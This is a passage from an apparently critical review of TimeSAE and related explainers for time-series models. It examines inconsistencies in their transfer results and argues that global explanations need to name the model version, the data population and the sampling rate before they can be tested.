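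TimeSAE's counterfactual term is meant to make each concept affect the model's output similarly wherever it occurs. TimeSAE changes the same concept in two different series and trains the encoder so that the two outputs are more similar to each other than to the outputs after changing other concepts. As published, the term measures similarity by the angle between two output vectors. If a model outputs one positive number, such as the length of a long jump in one of the paper's datasets, this angle is always zero. The term then has no effect on the encoder's training unless the researchers rescale the outputs so that some are negative.

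Oublal and colleagues also prove that TimeSAE ranks two concepts correctly by their average effect on the output if its total error is less than half the difference between the effects. For example, if the true effects are 0.5 and 0.3 and the error is at most 0.09, the first estimate is at least 0.41 and the second is at most 0.39, so the order is right. However, nobody knows the true effects in a new context, so the condition can't be checked there.

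Oublal and colleagues acknowledge this but still report correlations of 0.79 to 0.83 between true and estimated effects for five changes of dataset. It is unclear what they used as the true effects. One of the five changes, from elite to intermediate long jumpers, is close to a test on different people, but their description of the data mentions only championship finals.

### Testing TimeSAE on a second county

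The main transfer test uses two years of hourly readings from electricity transformers in two counties. The datasets, ETTh1 and ETTh2, each contain the transformer's oil temperature and six measures of electrical load. Oublal and colleagues trained TimeSAE on ETTh1 and tested it on both. The table shows the AUPRC.

| Method | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSAE | 0.741 | 0.641 | 13% |
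| TimeX++ | 0.719 | 0.628 | 13% |
| TimeX | 0.702 | 0.611 | 13% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.418 | 0.388 | 7% |

TimeSAE scored highest on both datasets, but its score also fell the most of the four methods in absolute terms, by 0.100. Its lead over TimeX++ on ETTh2 was only 0.013, while each method's scores varied by 0.03 or more between random seeds. Oublal and colleagues attribute TimeSAE's robustness partly to the consistency term, but the transfer test doesn't include a version of TimeSAE without that term.

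In the appendix, TimeX falls only from 0.416 to 0.401 on the same test, or 4 per cent. TimeX lost either about as much as TimeSAE or much less, depending on which table is right.

A better reference point for the transferred explainer is one trained on ETTh2 itself, for which Oublal and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.836 with TimeSAE and 0.814 with TimeX++. Relative to these scores, training on data from a different county lowered each method's AUPRC by about 23 per cent. The table understates this loss because ETTh2 is the easier dataset for both methods.

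Integrated gradients are a useful control because they have no explainer to train. If the transfer test applied only the explainer to new data, integrated gradients should score the same on ETTh2 there as in the ordinary comparison. They scored 0.694 in the ordinary comparison and 0.388 in the transfer test, which suggests that the forecasting model was also applied to a county it was not trained on. The transfer scores would then reflect both the explainer's errors and changes in the model's behaviour. But the scores for integrated gradients on ETTh1 also differ, at 0.615 and 0.418, so the two tables may come from different experiments.

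All these scores depend on an answer key marking which inputs matter. Oublal and colleagues do not explain how they made one for the electricity transformer readings, which contain no planted pattern. Liu and colleagues used the main spike as the key for ECGs but treated their other real datasets, including the activity recordings in PAM, as having no known answer. Oublal and colleagues nevertheless report an AUPRC of 0.998 on PAM. Until they publish the keys, an AUPRC of 0.641 on ETTh2 is not evidence that the heatmap shows what the forecaster used.

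Another measure, which does not require known correct explanations, removes the relevant concepts, decodes the rest into a series *x*⁻ and calculates ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁻)‖². A higher score should mean that the concepts mattered more. From ETTh1 to ETTh2, the score fell by 1 per cent for TimeSAE (from 2.12 to 2.09), 3 per cent for TimeX++ and 5 or 6 per cent for integrated gradients, depending on the table. This is the best support for the claim that TimeSAE degrades less, but the falls for TimeSAE and TimeX++ are smaller than the variation between seeds. The scores for TimeSAE, TimeX++ and TimeX in the appendix's transfer test are also identical to those in the ordinary comparison on ETTh2, which does not appear to involve any transfer.

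The removal score can also stay high for the wrong reason, because it includes the autoencoder's own errors. Suppose a forecaster outputs 10 for a series, 9 for its reconstruction and 8 after the important concept is removed. The score is (10 − 8)² = 4, although removing the concept changed the output by only 1. If the reconstruction is worse in a new county, the outputs might be 10, 7 and 6. The score then rises to 16, although removing the concept still changes the output by only 1. In another test, on readings taken every 15 minutes, the score fell for TimeSAE but rose for TimeX and TimeX++. The rise probably doesn't mean that their explanations improved on unfamiliar data. Comparing the output after removal with the output for the reconstruction would avoid this problem.

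There is a further unexplained coincidence. The ETTh1 scores of 0.741 and 2.12 appear again in a study of TimeSAE's components on FreqShapes, an artificial dataset of regularly spaced spikes. Two unrelated datasets would rarely match to three digits on one measure and two decimal places on another, so a labelling or copying error seems likely. If 0.741 really is the FreqShapes result, it is lower than the scores that Liu and colleagues published for the same dataset: 0.752 for integrated gradients, 0.832 for TimeX and 0.891 for TimeX++. (The classifiers may have differed.)

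### The same model on a different population

Even with a perfect explainer, a global explanation can be correct for old data and wrong for new data. Suppose a forecaster subtracts 2 megawatts from its forecast for every euro by which the electricity price exceeds 100. If the price stayed below 100 throughout 2019, "the model ignores price" was true of every forecast that year. When the price reaches 150 in 2022, the same model, with unchanged weights, lowers its forecast by 100 megawatts because the price is now in a range that the 2019 data didn't cover.

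A definition of global explanation can allow for this by naming a reference distribution, as *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* does. In practice, that distribution is the set of series used to compute the explanation, so an explanation computed on 2019 data would still describe 2019 when read in 2022.

Ribeiro and colleagues experimented with a text classifier that relied on email headers. This reliance explained its outputs on the original test data but could not explain its outputs on websites, which have no email headers.

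A rule's precision can also change when the data contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions. Suppose a hospital uses two types of heart recorder, and a rule predicts the classifier's output for 98 per cent of traces from the first type and 68 per cent from the second. If 90 per cent of the hospital's traces come from the first type, the overall precision is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95. At a hospital where only 30 per cent do, it is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.68 = 0.77. Someone who knew the precision for each type could have predicted this drop from the second hospital's mix of recorders.

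Several traces from one patient are not independent evidence that a rule works. If a rule is right on 190 of 200 traces, the range of 0.91 to 0.97 for its accuracy assumes that the traces are independent, as they might be if each came from a different patient. Suppose the 200 traces came from 20 patients, with ten each, and all ten errors came from one patient. The rule then worked for 19 of the 20 patients, and the true share of patients for whom it works could plausibly be as low as 0.75. A hospital that wants to explain outputs for new patients should therefore test the rule on patients whose traces were not used to build it.

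A change of sampling rate can make an explanation false if it describes inputs by clock time instead of by number of steps. Suppose an hourly forecaster relies on the reading 24 steps back, and its developers describe this as "the same hour yesterday". If the model is then given readings taken every 15 minutes, it still relies on the reading 24 steps back, but that reading is only six hours old, so the developers' description is no longer true. The forecasts will probably be poor too, and an explanation in terms of steps would help an engineer find out why.

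### Retrained models

Retraining replaces the model's function, and when neighbouring readings are strongly correlated, very different functions can be almost equally accurate. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be demand at 17:00 and 18:00, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.99. Suppose later demand equals *X*₂ plus unpredictable noise with a variance of 0.5. One forecaster outputs *X*₂ and has an average squared error of 0.5. Another outputs ½*X*₁ + ½*X*₂, which adds ¼ × 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.005 to the error, an increase of only 1 per cent. Yet the 17:00 reading has no weight in the first forecaster and half the weight in the second. A neural network could learn something close to either function, depending on its random starting weights.

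The choice matters if the correlation changes. If it falls to 0.5 in another city and later demand still follows *X*₂, the second forecaster's error rises to 0.75 while the first's stays at 0.5. The two are almost equally accurate on the original data, but a correct attribution would have shown that they rely on different inputs.

Frye and colleagues trained such a pair of networks on census data. The two networks make nearly identical predictions but have different interventional Shapley values for sex. This example does not show how often ordinary retraining has this effect, because Frye and colleagues produced the difference deliberately and used tabular data, not time series.

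Oublal and colleagues provide a less controlled comparison on time series, using TimeSAE to explain 24-hour forecasts from 48 hours of ETTh1 data. For Informer, a network designed for long series, the heatmap highlighted steps around 10 and 30 as well as the end of the history. For several other models, including the large pretrained forecasters Chronos and TimeGPT, it mostly highlighted the end. These models differ in design and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a random seed. The heatmaps could also be inaccurate for any of the models.

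Engineers could measure how the training seed affects attributions by training ten copies of one network with different seeds, discarding any that are clearly less accurate, and comparing the attributions for the same series. They would also need to repeat the attribution several times on a single copy, because LIME and KernelSHAP results vary between runs. Only disagreement beyond that variation would reflect differences between the copies.

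A summary that predicts a model's outputs holds more reliably after retraining than a claim about which readings the model uses. Suppose a summary matches a two-class model on 95 per cent of a set of series, and the retrained model gives the same class as the old one on 90 per cent of the set. The summary will then match the retrained model on between 85 and 95 per cent. Attributions have no such bound. In the forecasting example, the two models' outputs typically differ by only 0.07, but the weight on the 17:00 reading changes from 0 to ½.

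Oublal and colleagues queried TimeGPT through its provider's interface. A provider can replace the model behind such an interface at any time, and users may not know that it has changed. An explanation of a remote model therefore needs to include at least the date of the queries, and preferably the model's version number.

### What a global explanation has to specify

"The model diagnoses heart attacks from the stretch after the main spike" gives a second hospital nothing definite to test. A version that can be tested might read as follows:

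*For version 4 of the classifier, on 12-lead traces recorded from adults at hospital A during 2025 at 100 readings per second, the output is "heart attack" for 95 per cent of the traces whose average in the third lead over the 0.3 seconds after the main spike exceeds the resting level (190 of 200 traces, from 200 patients).*

The second hospital can select its own traces that meet the condition, run version 4 on them and count the outputs. Knowing the original population and period helps it spot differences that might matter, such as treating children or using new recorders. The version number lets readers see that a retrained classifier needs a new test. Because the stretch is given in seconds, the condition can be used at other sampling rates. If the explanation came from a trained explainer such as TimeX++ or TimeSAE, the statement should also give the explainer's version and training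 data, since the explainer can fail on new data even if the classifier doesn't.

The hospital can run this check without diagnoses, because it compares the rule with the classifier's output, not with what is actually wrong with the patient. If about a fifth of traces meet the rule's condition, the hospital needs around 1,000 traces to get 200 test cases, which gives the measured precision a margin of about three percentage points. A fall from 0.95 to 0.77 would be obvious, but a fall to 0.93 could easily be chance. To find out whether the classifier still uses the stretch after the spike, the hospital would also have to alter that stretch in its own traces.
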